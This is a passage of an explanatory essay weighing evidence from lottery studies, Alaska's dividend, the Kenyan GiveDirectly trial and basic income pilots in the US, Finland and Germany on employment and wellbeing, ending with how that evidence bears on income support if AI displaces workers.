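Supporters of a basic income want to pay everyone for life. Nearly all the trials paid a small share of the population for a few years, and recipients paid no extra tax to fund the payments. These differences affect work in opposite directions, so a national scheme could change employment more or less than the pilots did.

### What a pilot leaves out

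A short trial of a flat payment probably understates how much less people would work if the payment were permanent, because few will quit a steady job for money that soon stops. In the Seattle and Denver trials, people on five-year plans cut their work more than people on three-year plans. Trials that pay scattered households also understate the reduction, because they miss the influence between neighbours that researchers think they saw in the town of Dauphin.

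When everyone in a town has more money, shops and builders get more customers and need more staff. A trial that pays 1,000 people across two states creates hardly any such jobs, so it overstates the fall in employment that a payment to everyone would cause. But the extra spending is largest when the money comes from outside the town. If the government taxes the same residents to pay for the scheme, total spending rises only if recipients spend more of the money than the taxpayers would have.

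Employers would also raise wages, which would draw some people back to work, so pilots overstate the fall in work for this reason too. Firms might also offer shorter hours. With more part-time jobs available, fewer people might stop working altogether than in Texas and Illinois, but more might cut their hours.

Pilots tend to understate how much a national basic income would reduce work, because they leave out the taxes that would fund it. The exception is people who would pay more in those taxes than they receive. They would end up poorer, which may lead them to work more.

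### Lottery winners

A large lottery prize resembles a payment for life, because the winner can spread it over as many years as they like. Winners are drawn at random, so economists can compare them with similar players who won less.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, describes an early study of this kind by Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001), who surveyed lottery players in Massachusetts. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 11 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. The estimate was sensitive to a few people who had won more than $2 million, and it covered only winners who agreed to release their earnings records.

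Cesarini and colleagues avoided the second problem by using Swedish government registers, which cover nearly everyone. Their sample had about 247,000 observations of players aged 21 to 64, who won roughly $650 million in total. People who buy more tickets win more often, so the researchers compared each winner only with players who had the same chance of winning the prize.

A prize of $140,000 reduced the winner's earnings by about $1,500 a year, or 5.5% of average earnings. Earnings fell immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years. Most of the reduction came from winners working fewer hours, and they were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation. The reduction was 23% larger when the spouse's earnings were included.

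Americans seem to reduce their earnings more than Swedes do after winning a lottery. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to compare winners' earnings before and after a win between 1999 and 2016. For each extra $100 of wealth, households earned $2.30 less a year, compared with about $1.35 less in Sweden when spouses are included. The drop was $1.30 for the poorest quarter of American households and $3.10 for the richest.

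### Why the loss per dollar depends on how fast people spend

Golosov and colleagues also report that households lose about 50 cents of earnings per dollar of unearned income, far more than the 28 cents in Texas and Illinois. To get this figure from a loss of $2.30 per $100 of wealth, they had to convert a single prize into a yearly amount. The next table shows how much this conversion affects the estimate, using a $100,000 prize that earns 2.5% interest and reduces household earnings by $2,300 a year.

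| Years over which the winner spends the prize | Income from the prize, per year | Earnings lost per dollar of that income |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $11,400 | 20 cents |
| 20 | $6,400 | 36 cents |
| 30 | $4,800 | 48 cents |
| 40 | $4,000 | 58 cents |

The household gives up the same $2,300 in every row. Only the assumption about spending changes, and it nearly triples the loss per dollar.

Golosov and colleagues first assumed that lottery winners spread the money evenly over the rest of their lives. They then dropped that assumption and used the investment income on winners' tax returns to work out how much of the money the winners used each year. The two methods gave similar answers, which suggests that winners did save most of the money for later.

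For Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues use a different measure, which is how much less a winner earns over the rest of their life for each dollar won. They estimate 15 to 17 cents for a 20-year-old and 4 cents for a 60-year-old, who has few working years left. So part of the gap between 50 cents and 17 cents comes from the difference in method. But Golosov and colleagues still find a clearly smaller response in Europe when they use comparable measures, and they warn against applying one country's results to another.

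Unlike the lottery winners, participants in the Texas and Illinois trial saved little and used most of their extra $11,400 a year as it arrived. If they had spread the three-year total of $34,200 over 40 years at the same interest rate, they would have been only about $1,400 a year better off, and a permanent payment would have made eight times as much difference. As it was, while the payment lasted it changed their standard of living about as much as a permanent one would have. The trial may therefore be a better guide to a lasting payment than economic theory would suggest.

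The lottery results give some support to this. If winners are assumed to spend a prize over 30 years, the poorest quarter of American households lose about 27 cents of earnings per dollar, almost the same as the household loss in Texas and Illinois. The match depends partly on the choice of 30 years, since the figure would be 20 cents over 20 years and 33 cents over 40. A lottery winner can also buy a house or retire early, which someone on $1,000 a month cannot do.

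### The Cherokee casino payments

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, shares casino profits among its members with no work conditions and no end date. Jones and Marinescu (2022) report in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* that Akee and colleagues (2010) found the payments did not change how much people worked.

This result is evidence against the fear that a lasting payment would cause many people to stop working. But people received the money because they were members of the tribe, so the result is less secure than one from a lottery. A casino also brings jobs to the area, which could hide a fall in people's willingness to work. And because the tribe is a small part of the regional population, the payments cannot show how wages and hiring would change if everyone received them.

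### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the closest thing in a rich country to a permanent payment to everyone. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund it built with oil revenue. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) puts the dividend at about $1,040 per person in 1984 and $3,800 in 2022, in 2026 dollars. Jones and Marinescu estimate that the average household received about $3,900 a year over the period they studied.

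Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so the state has no control group. Jones and Marinescu built one from a weighted average of other states, a method called synthetic control. Suppose 64% of Alaskans had a job before the dividend, compared with 60% of people in one state and 66% in another. An average that gives the second state twice the weight of the first also comes to 64%. Jones and Marinescu used a computer to choose weights that made the average similar to Alaska in age, sex, education and industry as well. They then used the average's employment rate after 1982 to estimate what Alaska's would have been without the dividend.

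The table compares Alaska from 1982 to 2014 with a blend of other states matched to it on the years 1977 to 1981. Each outcome has its own blend. The one for employment combines Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a job | +0.1 points | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| Share of people working part time | +1.8 points | +0.4 to +3.2 |
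| Weekly hours of people with a job | −0.8 hours | −1.8 to +0.2 |

To find out how often such gaps appear by chance, Jones and Marinescu repeated the exercise 1,836 times, mostly for states and years in which no dividend began. The gap in employment was larger than Alaska's in about 94% of the results, but the gap in part-time work was at least as large as Alaska's in only 2%.

Some Alaskans may have moved from full-time to part-time jobs, or people who had not worked before may have taken part-time jobs. The rise in part-time work was concentrated among married women, whose part-time rate went up by 3.5 percentage points. But the results depend on which states Alaska is compared with. When Jones and Marinescu used the same blend of states for both outcomes, employment rose by 3.2 points. The rise in part-time work shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

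Jones and Marinescu think that local spending made up for people's reduced willingness to work. Based on the Swedish lotteries, they calculate that the dividend should lower employment by 1.7 points. Studies of government spending suggest that the dividend should also create enough jobs to raise employment by 1.0 point, for a net fall of 0.7 points. Their estimate of +0.1 points is close to that, but its interval also includes the 1.7-point fall expected without any effect from local spending, so the data cannot show that such an effect occurred.

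They also looked for signs of extra local spending by comparing industries. Employment fell by 4.8 points in industries that sell outside the state and hardly changed in those that serve local customers, which is the pattern extra local spending would produce. However, the blended states had matched Alaska very poorly on these measures before 1982, and the authors treat this evidence as only suggestive.

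Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, which may have encouraged work and so affected the comparison. Jones and Marinescu found no sign of this, though they had little time to detect it before the dividend began. *Control VAR* (2025) points out that their estimate rests on a single event with five years of earlier data.

### Why another Alaskan study found less work

Feinberg and Kuehn (2018) found that Alaska's dividend reduces work. The dividend changes from year to year, and a family of five receives more than a couple, so the researchers could compare how much people worked when they received more or less money. For each 10% rise in unearned income, men worked 1% to 1.5% less, single women 0.9% to 1.4% less and married women 1.1% to 1.8% less.

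Both studies can be right. If the dividend creates jobs in shops and restaurants, families can apply for them whether their dividends are large or small. Comparing those families therefore leaves out the effect of the new jobs and captures only the income effect, whereas comparing Alaska with other states captures both. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2025), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, likewise warn that trials of targeted payments leave out the extra demand for workers that a universal payment may create.

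The dividend is also much smaller than most proposals for a basic income. Jones and Marinescu's method implies that a permanent payment of $12,000 a year per household would lower employment by about 5 percentage points through the income effect. That is close to the 4.1-point drop in Texas and Illinois, though the calculation relies on data from Swedish lottery winners, and American winners cut their work more. Local spending might restore 3 of the 5 points, but only if the money came from a source like oil rather than residents' own taxes.

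### Kenya: the same money with different promises

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, is running a trial in rural Kenya that directly tests whether the promised length of a payment matters. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the early results. Two of its authors are unpaid directors of the charity.

The researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. In 44 villages, every adult receives about $0.75 a day for 12 years. In 80 villages, adults received the same amount for only two years, and in 71 they received about $500 at the start. The other 100 villages got nothing. By the main survey in late 2019 and early 2020, adults in all three paid groups had received roughly the same total, but only those in the 12-year villages could expect much more.

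The table shows the effect on the hours a household worked in a year and on the number of businesses, including farms, in a village.

| | Control villages | 12-year payment | Two-year payment | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in wage work | 1,032 | −100 | −69 | −27 |
| Hours in own non-farm business | 523 | +96 | +91 | +82 |
| Hours on own farm | 1,197 | +66 | +88 | +25 |
| Total hours | 2,752 | +62 | +110 | +79 |
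| Businesses per village | 73 | +10 | +3 | +15 |

Total work did not fall in any group. In the 12-year villages, the interval estimate for the change in hours runs from a 3% fall to a 7% rise. People there moved from working for others, mostly on farms, to working for themselves, mostly in small shops.

The two-year payment's effect on total hours predicted the 12-year payment's fairly well, but its effect on business did not. Villages promised 12 years of payments gained about three times as many businesses as those promised two, though that difference could be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that opening a shop takes a large sum at the start and steady money afterwards. People with ten more years of income ahead have a reason to save for a shop, and those in the 12-year villages did put much more into savings clubs. The researchers warn against using short pilots to forecast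 the effects of a lasting policy.

Wages for farm and building work also rose during the trial as villagers gave up such jobs, and workers from outside the village seem to have replaced them. Fewer outside workers would be available under a national scheme. The researchers could not detect a change in consumer prices, but landowners said their land had gained 15% to 20% in value. That fits John Arnold's prediction that universal payments would make housing more expensive.

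### Why the Kenyan results may not apply to rich countries

In the initial survey, 85% of households had gone hungry at least once in the past year. People that poor need extra income more than extra free time, so the income effect is likely to be weak. Wage work made up only about 38% of the hours worked in the control villages, and a few hundred dollars could stock a shop. In rich countries, most workers have an employer, and starting a business usually costs more. The payments in Texas and Illinois hardly changed the share of people who had ever started a business.

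The money also came from donors, and added about 11% to spending in a typical village. If the Kenyan government raised the same sum in taxes, those taxes would offset some of that increase. An outside reviewer quoted in *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* raised a similar doubt about how far the trial's results apply to a whole economy, and noted that self-reported answers could be biased.

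Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when Covid-19 arrived, but still went hungry less often than people in the control villages.

### Who gains and who pays

In a hypothetical country of five adults who together earn $200,000 a year, paying each adult $12,000 a year would cost the government $60,000. A new 30% tax on all earnings would cover this.

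| Earnings | Payment | New tax | Change in income | Income effect on work | Substitution effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 | Less | Less |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 | +$9,000 | Less | Less |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | +$3,000 | Less | Less |
| $50,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 | −$3,000 | More | Less |
| $110,000 | $12,000 | $33,000 | −$21,000 | More | Less |

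The three people who earn less than the average of $40,000 gain, and the two who earn more lose. All five now keep 70 cents of each extra dollar they earn instead of the whole dollar. The three who gain have reason to work less, both because they are richer and because extra work pays less. Extra work also pays less for the two who lose, but being poorer gives them a reason to work more, and in theory either effect could be stronger.

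If the payment replaces a means-tested benefit, a jobless person can have a stronger reason to work despite the tax. Someone who would have lost $9,600 a year in benefits by taking an $18,000 job gains $12,600 from it instead of $8,400.

The tax rate may have to rise above 30% if people work less. If total earnings fall by 5%, to $190,000, a 30% tax raises only $57,000. The government would then need a rate of nearly 32% to pay for the same $12,000, and the higher rate would discourage work a little more.

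Alaska pays its dividend without a new tax, but the state could have spent the money on something else. Jones and Marinescu found signs that Alaska spent less on education after the dividend began, though the blend of other states they compared it with was again a poor match.

In the example, the gains and losses add up to zero, so the income effects partly cancel out across the country. The income effects might even raise total earnings slightly if better-off people respond more strongly to a change in income, as they did among American lottery winners. Most of the fall in work would then come from the tax. A pilot that adds a flat payment cannot measure the tax's effect, and it includes only people who gain.

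## Wellbeing and time: whether less paid work counts as a loss

When recipients work less, the government loses some tax revenue. Whether the recipients themselves lose anything depends on what they do with the time and how their lives go. The trials measured both, but how much weight to give those results depends on people's values.

### Finland: fewer people treated for poor mental health

Near the end of the Finnish trial, interviewers telephoned the 2,000 recipients and a sample of 5,000 controls. Recipients reported being more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain than controls. But the same survey gave a misleading picture of employment, and only 31% of recipients and 20% of controls responded. Jauhiainen, Kangas and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the experiment* that some groups were much less likely to answer than others. About a quarter of the people in the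 trial had a foreign first language, compared with 13% of the recipients and 10% of the controls who responded.

The researchers gave more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, which corrects for language, age and other recorded characteristics, but not for mood. Depressed people may be less willing to talk to an interviewer. Recipients also knew they were in a famous experiment and may have wanted it to look successful. Jauhiainen and colleagues therefore avoided claiming that the payment had caused the difference.

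Salokangas and colleagues used health registers, which don't depend on who answers a telephone survey, to count people who bought prescribed psychiatric medicines and people who had contact with primary care about their mental health. The table shows the difference between recipients and controls in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Share at the start | Before the trial | During the trial | Two years after |
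|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought psychiatric medicines | 20.0% | −0.8 (−2.4 to +0.8) | −1.6 (−3.2 to 0.0) | −1.3 (−3.1 to +0.5) |
| Had psychiatric contact in primary care | 6.6% | −0.4 (−1.4 to +0.6) | −1.5 (−2.3 to −0.7) | −0.1 (−1.1 to +0.9) |

The fall in care contacts, nearly a quarter of the starting level, is the stronger result. The fall in medicine purchases is only just significant, and recipients were already 0.8 percentage points less likely to buy these medicines before the trial began, so the payment may explain only half of the gap.

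Fewer appointments could also mean that people had stopped seeking help. Salokangas and colleagues think this unlikely. They cite a 2025 study in which Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho found that purchases of other medicines did not fall, and that the drop in purchases of psychiatric medicines was largest among people who had not taken them before. A stronger objection is that the activation model put more pressure on the control group in 2018, so part of the difference may come from extra strain on controls.

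After the trial, the difference in care contacts disappeared. Salokangas and colleagues conclude that the mental health effects had largely faded. But a lasting benefit is still possible, because the estimate for medicines hardly changed in size, though it became less certain.

Recipients who stayed out of work were no richer, so any relief they felt must have come from something else, such as the guarantee of payment or less paperwork. Salokangas and colleagues put more emphasis on higher disposable income, but the increase went mainly to the minority who found jobs.

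### Stockton: less distress before the pandemic

In Stockton, the evaluators measured anxiety and depression with the Kessler 10, a questionnaire scored from 10 to 50. West and Castro interpret a score below 20 as meaning that a person is probably well, and a score from 20 to 24 as indicating a mild disorder. Recipients and controls both started at about 21. After a year of payments, recipients averaged 18.4 and controls 21.4. If the payment had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Uneven response rates weaken this result, as they do the employment result.

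By February 2021, nearly a year into the pandemic, the adjusted averages were 20.3 for recipients and 23.1 for controls. The gap was almost as wide as before, but West and Castro report no significant effect, probably because their test, as with employment, mainly measured further change since the year before. The benefit may therefore have lasted longer than the published conclusion suggests. Six months after the last payment, recipients scored slightly worse than controls, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

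The control group's finances also improved. In February 2020, about half of recipients could cover a $400 emergency, compared with 30% of controls. A year later the share was still about half among recipients but had risen to 40% among controls, perhaps because of federal pandemic aid.

### Texas and Illinois: a better first year

In the Texas and Illinois trial, recipients reported higher life satisfaction than controls in the first year, more positive feelings, and greater satisfaction with things like their health and standard of living. The difference was no longer significant in the second year, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower. Vivalt and colleagues put the overall effect on life satisfaction at −0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (interval −0.14 to +0.06), against a control average of 6.9. Later years count more in this estimate, so it mostly leaves out the early gain.

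Sarah Miller and colleagues found the same pattern for stress, mental health and food security in their companion study, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024). Physical health did not improve, and the researchers could rule out even small gains, including in blood tests. In another companion study, parents spent more on their children but reported that the children had more stress and developmental difficulties. This might be because the parents were watching their children more closely and noticed more problems.

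Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients got used to the money, a process psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. They note that a one-year trial might have led them to very different conclusions, and the significant fall in distress in Stockton was a one-year result. But the first year in Texas and Illinois coincided with the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 a month may have relieved more worry than it did later.

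### Germany: gains that outlasted the payments

The German results are far more favourable. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 controls. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers varied before the payments began. Life satisfaction rose by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.19 to 0.51), enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. Mental health improved by 0.31 and sense of purpose by 0.25.

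These gains did not fade during the three years. An index that combines them was 0.38 during the payments and 0.36 a year and a half after the last one. But recipients' lead in satisfaction with income fell from 0.68 six months into the trial to 0.35 at the end, and then to a level that could be due to chance.

Chance could plausibly explain why the German and American employment results differ, but not why the wellbeing results do. In the same units, the American interval for life satisfaction runs from about −0.08 to +0.03, so its upper end is far below the lower end of the German interval.

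Part of the German gain could come from the way people answered. More than two million people had applied, and about half of the final sample supported basic income. Recipients may have overstated their wellbeing to support the policy, and controls may have been disappointed at losing a lottery worth €43,200. Disappointment can't explain most of the gain in life satisfaction, because recipients' scores rose by 0.28 while controls' fell by only 0.08. It could explain about half of the difference in purpose, where recipients' scores rose by 0.12 and controls' fell by 0.13.

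Bohmann and colleagues consider such explanations unlikely. The decline in income satisfaction supports their view, since recipients trying to flatter the trial would have had no reason to report it. The researchers also planned to measure a stress hormone in participants' hair, which would have been a useful check, but too few people sent usable samples.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Bohmann and colleagues cite a study of Swedish lottery winners in which each $100,000 raised long-run life satisfaction by only 0.034 standard deviations. The German payments totalled less than half that sum but produced a gain ten times as large. Monthly payments may be better for people than a windfall, as the researchers argue, but a result so far from the Swedish estimate needs a second trial.

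### Why the gains might last in one country and fade in another

Bohmann and colleagues think the main difference is control over the money. The German recipients lived alone when they joined and could spend €1,200 as they liked, while the American payment went to households with three members on average. Recipients in Germany used the money to see friends, travel and save, and reported feeling more in charge of their lives. The American results could help test this explanation, because some of those recipients also lived alone. If it is right, their gains should have lasted longer.

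The researchers also suggest that the Americans lost some of the benefit because they worked less, since a job provides routine and company as well as pay. Working less can account for only a small part of the gap. About 4 more people in 100 were out of work because of the payment, so even if each of them lost a full standard deviation of life satisfaction, the average would fall by 0.04 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of the difference between the two trials.

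Savings may matter more. German recipients saved about €450 a month more than they otherwise would have, or about €16,000 by the end, while the Americans saved almost nothing. Someone who spends the whole payment gets used to a higher standard of living and then loses it, whereas someone who saves becomes steadily more secure and still has the money when the payments stop. The Germans could afford to save because 94% of them had paid work and Germany has near-universal health insurance. The savings explanation is still a guess, because no trial has assigned some recipients to save and others to spend.

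### Where the freed hours went

Vivalt and colleagues gave participants in Texas and Illinois a phone app to record how they used their time. On one random weekday and one random weekend day each month, participants logged their activities in 15-minute blocks. In these diaries, work fell by about 1.4 hours a week, close to the survey figure.

Most of the freed time went to leisure. Social and solitary leisure together rose the most, though neither rose significantly on its own. Recipients also spent a little more time on travel other than commuting. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise, job searching or self-improvement, and Vivalt and colleagues say they can rule out even small changes in these. Recipients did not spend significantly more time with friends or children either, and the change closest to significance was a fall in time spent with their boss.

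A few people could have changed their lives without moving these averages much. A reduction of 1.4 hours a week is 12 minutes a day, so if a third of it had gone to childcare, average childcare time would have risen by only four minutes a day. Even so, the diaries are evidence against the argument that recipients mainly swap paid work for care. Recipients with children did not spend more time looking after them, and people without children cut their work most.

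The evidence that recipients studied more is weak. The small increase among younger Americans could be due to chance, and the payments seem to have led older participants to complete slightly less post-secondary education. In Germany, Bernhard and colleagues found a small increase in enrolment in training or education.

The German recipients also spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends than the control group, which averaged 8.5 hours. They may also have slept 1.2 to 2.5 hours more a week, but only the higher estimate, which adjusts for how much people slept before the trial, is statistically significant.

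### What free time is worth to the person who takes it

Economists usually judge a benefit by what people choose to do with it. If a woman receives $1,000 a month and gives up an evening shift that paid $200, she has $800 more to spend and some free evenings. She could have kept the shift and had the full $1,000, so the evenings must be worth at least $200 to her. A critic who says the payment made her only $800 better off gives those evenings no value, while a supporter who adds their value to the full $1,000 counts the $200 twice.

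More generally, the envelope theorem implies that a small payment benefits the recipient by about the amount of the payment, however much she changes her hours. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity explains that she could always keep the money and carry on as before, and that someone already working the hours that suit her best gains very little more by adjusting them. A large payment may be worth slightly more than its face value, because it allows bigger changes.

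Vivalt and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, asking policymakers to remember that recipients' choices showed how highly they value time away from work.

This reasoning assumes that people can choose their hours and foresee the consequences. But many low-paid jobs have fixed hours, and someone who leaves one may not realise how hard it will be to find another.

People may also underestimate what a job gives them besides pay. The sociologist Marie Jahoda argued that work provides a daily routine, social contact, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describes a trial in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl that offered a guaranteed job to every resident out of work for more than nine months. Almost everyone accepted. Participants gained in routine, social contact, shared purpose and regular activity, and also in social recognition,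 which the researchers measured instead of status.

The Austrian result is good evidence that work can benefit long-term unemployed people in ways that cash alone does not. It is weaker evidence for pushing people into jobs, because participants were free to refuse. It is also little help in judging the effects of quitting a tiring job. A warehouse worker who quits may miss the company of colleagues but also be free of back pain.

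The American wellbeing figures also leave open whether less paid work counts as a loss. Average life satisfaction did not fall noticeably, but so few people stopped working that a serious drop among them would not have shown in the average.

Being able to leave a job can help even people who stay, because employers have more reason to treat workers well if they know those workers could afford to quit. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describes this as one of the main benefits of an unconditional payment. Trial results are mixed. In Germany, satisfaction with work rose by about 0.24 standard deviations in the second half of the trial, but recipients in Texas and Illinois saw no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

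### Benefit per dollar of public cost

Even if recipients are right to value their free time, they pay less tax when they earn less, and other people have to make up the difference. One way to count both the benefit to recipients and the lost tax is to use the marginal value of public funds, which is what a payment is worth to recipients divided by what it costs the government after changes in tax revenue.

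In Germany, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, the small shift towards part-time work reduced taxes and social insurance contributions by about €90 a month per recipient. If the €1,200 payment was worth its face value to recipients, the ratio is

1,200 / (1,200 + 90) ≈ 0.93.

Each euro of public cost therefore gave recipients a benefit worth 93 cents. The shift could be due to chance, so the true ratio of benefit to cost might be 1 or somewhat below 0.93. A payment that led people to earn more and pay more tax would have a ratio above 1.

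A programme with a ratio below 1 can still be a good idea, since most people think a euro does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. But the ratio leaves out the harm done by raising the money. If higher taxes discourage work, so that each euro raised costs taxpayers €1.20 in total, 93 cents for recipients has to matter at least as much as €1.20 for taxpayers. It does if a recipient's euro matters at least about 1.3 times as much as a taxpayer's.

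The next table applies the ratio to Texas and Illinois, where each dollar paid out reduced household earnings by about 28 cents and tax revenue by about 4 cents. The table's four people all accept those figures. The third believes that work has benefits, worth a quarter of the pay, that recipients overlook when they decide to work less.

| What the person believes | Benefit per dollar paid | Public cost | Ratio |
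|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients are the best judges of their own time | $1.00 | $1.04 | 0.96 |
| Only extra income counts, and free time is worth nothing | $0.72 | $1.04 | 0.69 |
| Recipients overlook the hidden benefits of work | $0.93 | $1.04 | 0.89 |
| Recipients judge well, and their dollars count double | $2.00 | $1.04 | 1.92 |

The highest ratio is nearly three times the lowest, although everyone in the table agrees on how much less people worked. Better employment data would therefore do little to narrow the gap. If earnings fell twice as much, the lost tax would be 8 cents and the first person's ratio would drop only from 0.96 to 0.93. The second person's would drop from 0.69 to 0.41, because that person counts every lost dollar of earnings as a loss to the recipient.

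The size of the response would matter more to all four if it lasted. Price and Song found lower earnings among the Seattle and Denver recipients decades after the payments ended. Such a drop in earnings would reduce tax revenue, adding to the public cost long after the benefit had stopped.

Someone could also reject the whole method and judge the payments by how people say they feel. By that measure, $36,000 made the average American recipient feel better for about one year, while €43,200 made the average German recipient feel better for at least four and a half. A person who trusts both results could oppose the American programme and support the German one without looking at the employment figures.

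## What the pilots can say about income support if AI displaces workers

The leaders of several AI companies say that AI may leave many people without paid work, and that governments would then have to support them. Campaigners and critics both look to the pilots for evidence on how such support would turn out. But the pilots measured how many people choose to work less while jobs are available, which is a different problem from employers no longer wanting to hire people because of AI.

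### The proposals in late 2026

Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei writes that if the demand for labour fell greatly and permanently, much of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. He mentions a basic income as one option, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains.

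Elon Musk predicts that work will become optional within 10 to 20 years and that everyone will have a "universal high income". In the remarks that Knight quotes, Musk doesn't say how much this income would be or how it would be funded. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, describes it as a government payment.

Sam Altman, who helped fund the trial in Texas and Illinois, no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own. According to Knight, he told The Atlantic in May 2026 that he prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute". A wealth fund would own assets on behalf of citizens, and universal basic compute would give each person a share of the computing power that AI runs on.

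A fund that gave people a share of AI companies' earnings would work partly as insurance, because it would pay most if those companies became very profitable, which may also be when most jobs had gone. But if competition kept profits low, workers could lose their jobs and still receive little. The fund would also have to be enormous, because at a return of 4% a year it would need $300,000 of assets for every adult it paid $12,000 a year.

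*Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) describes another idea, an "automation dividend". A government would tax part of the productivity gains from AI and use the money to create an income floor for workers who lose out. Some Americans want payments tied to data centres instead. Santens (2026), in *ITSA Newsletter*, lists a think tank's plan to pay rural households up to $8,900 a year, and a developer's offer of $10,000 to every household in a Pennsylvania township, which the residents turned down. Payments like these would go to people based on where they live, whether or not AI had affected their work.

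### Which pilots each side cites

The article on the automation dividend that Mureithi summarises uses Stockton and Alaska to argue that unconditional payments do not discourage work. Stockton's trial was too small to show this. Alaska's dividend is more useful because its money comes from an industry, as it would with a tax on AI, instead of from workers' wages. But the dividend is far smaller than the payments AI leaders have in mind.

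In a later article, Mureithi argues that cash does not inevitably make people unwilling to work, citing the trial in Texas and Illinois, where recipients worked a little over an hour less a week. The Daily Economy's critic cites the fall in employment in the four largest pilots. The critic expects AI to destroy some jobs and create others, as mechanisation, computers and the internet did, and therefore thinks the problem will be temporary, whereas a basic income would be permanent.

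Critics who expect displaced workers to find other jobs soon can reasonably cite the pilots' employment results, because in that case it matters whether cash makes people slower to take a job. Even the favourable results are much less useful to supporters who expect mass unemployment, because the pilots took place where most people who wanted work could find it.

Some supporters of basic income would rather leave AI out of the argument. The Week's *Big Tech's answer for AI-driven job loss* quotes the Vox journalist Oshan Jarow, who points out that Silicon Valley's support might disappear if the job losses never come, while the case for using cash to reduce poverty would remain. Mureithi also worries that technology companies could use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance while a few owners keep the gains. That objection applies more to a fixed payment than to Altman's idea of shared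 ownership.

### Is AI already reducing employment?

The evidence from 2026 on whether AI is displacing workers is mixed. Mureithi reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, recorded 87,000 American job cuts between January and May that employers attributed to AI. This count depends on the reasons employers give, and some may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. It also leaves out any jobs AI created.

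Researchers have found clearer signs of weaker employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

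Not all forecasts point to mass unemployment either. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Andrea Nahles, head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, thinks AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years while a similar number of new ones appear. Even so, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that basic income deserves serious consideration. If Nahles is right, Germany's main difficulty will be moving people between jobs, since a bank clerk, for example, may lack the skills for the new ones.

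### Choosing to work less and losing a job

Suppose a household has an income of $60,000 a year after tax and starts to receive another $12,000, a rise of 20%. In Texas and Illinois, hours of work fell by about 1.6% for each 10% rise in after-tax income, which is an elasticity of −0.16. Applied to this household, it gives

20% × −0.16 = −3.2%.

Most of the fall in hours in that trial came from people not working at all, so a 3.2% fall would mean roughly 3% fewer people in work. If 80 in 100 adults would have a job without the payment, about 77 would have one with it.

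This estimate is rough even for people with secure jobs. Households in the trial had an average income of $29,900, and nobody knows whether households with twice as much would respond in the same proportion. Another result from the trial, a loss of 28 cents in household earnings per dollar received, would imply a drop of $3,360 a year, or 5.6% of this household's income.

Suppose the household has one earner, and her employer replaces her with an AI system. If savings and unemployment benefit leave the household with $15,000 a year, the $12,000 payment is an 80% increase, and the same formula predicts that she will work 13% less. But she no longer has any hours to cut. Even with the payment, her household is $33,000 a year poorer than before, so she has more reason to look for work than she did before losing her job.

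She may still search less hard with the payment than she would without it. Whether this reduces employment depends on how many jobs there are. The next table uses an example of 100 people in one occupation, of whom 80 want a job if they don't receive the payment and 77 want one if they do.

| State of the labour market | Jobs open to them | Employed without the payment | Employed with the payment |
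|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs plentiful | 100 | 80 | 77 |
| Jobs scarce in this occupation | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Little paid work left | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If 80 people are looking for 40 jobs and three stop looking, the other 77 have a better chance of getting one. In practice, employers might take longer to fill a job with fewer applicants, or have to offer more pay and so create fewer jobs. Employment would still fall less than in a market with plenty of jobs.

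If 100 people are competing for 40 jobs, a trial could wrongly suggest that cash payments reduce total employment. If 50 of them receive the cash and search less hard, they might get 18 of the jobs while the 50 controls get 22. Employment would be 36% among recipients and 44% among controls, an apparent fall of 8 percentage points, even though the payment had not reduced the number of people in work.

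### When jobs are plentiful

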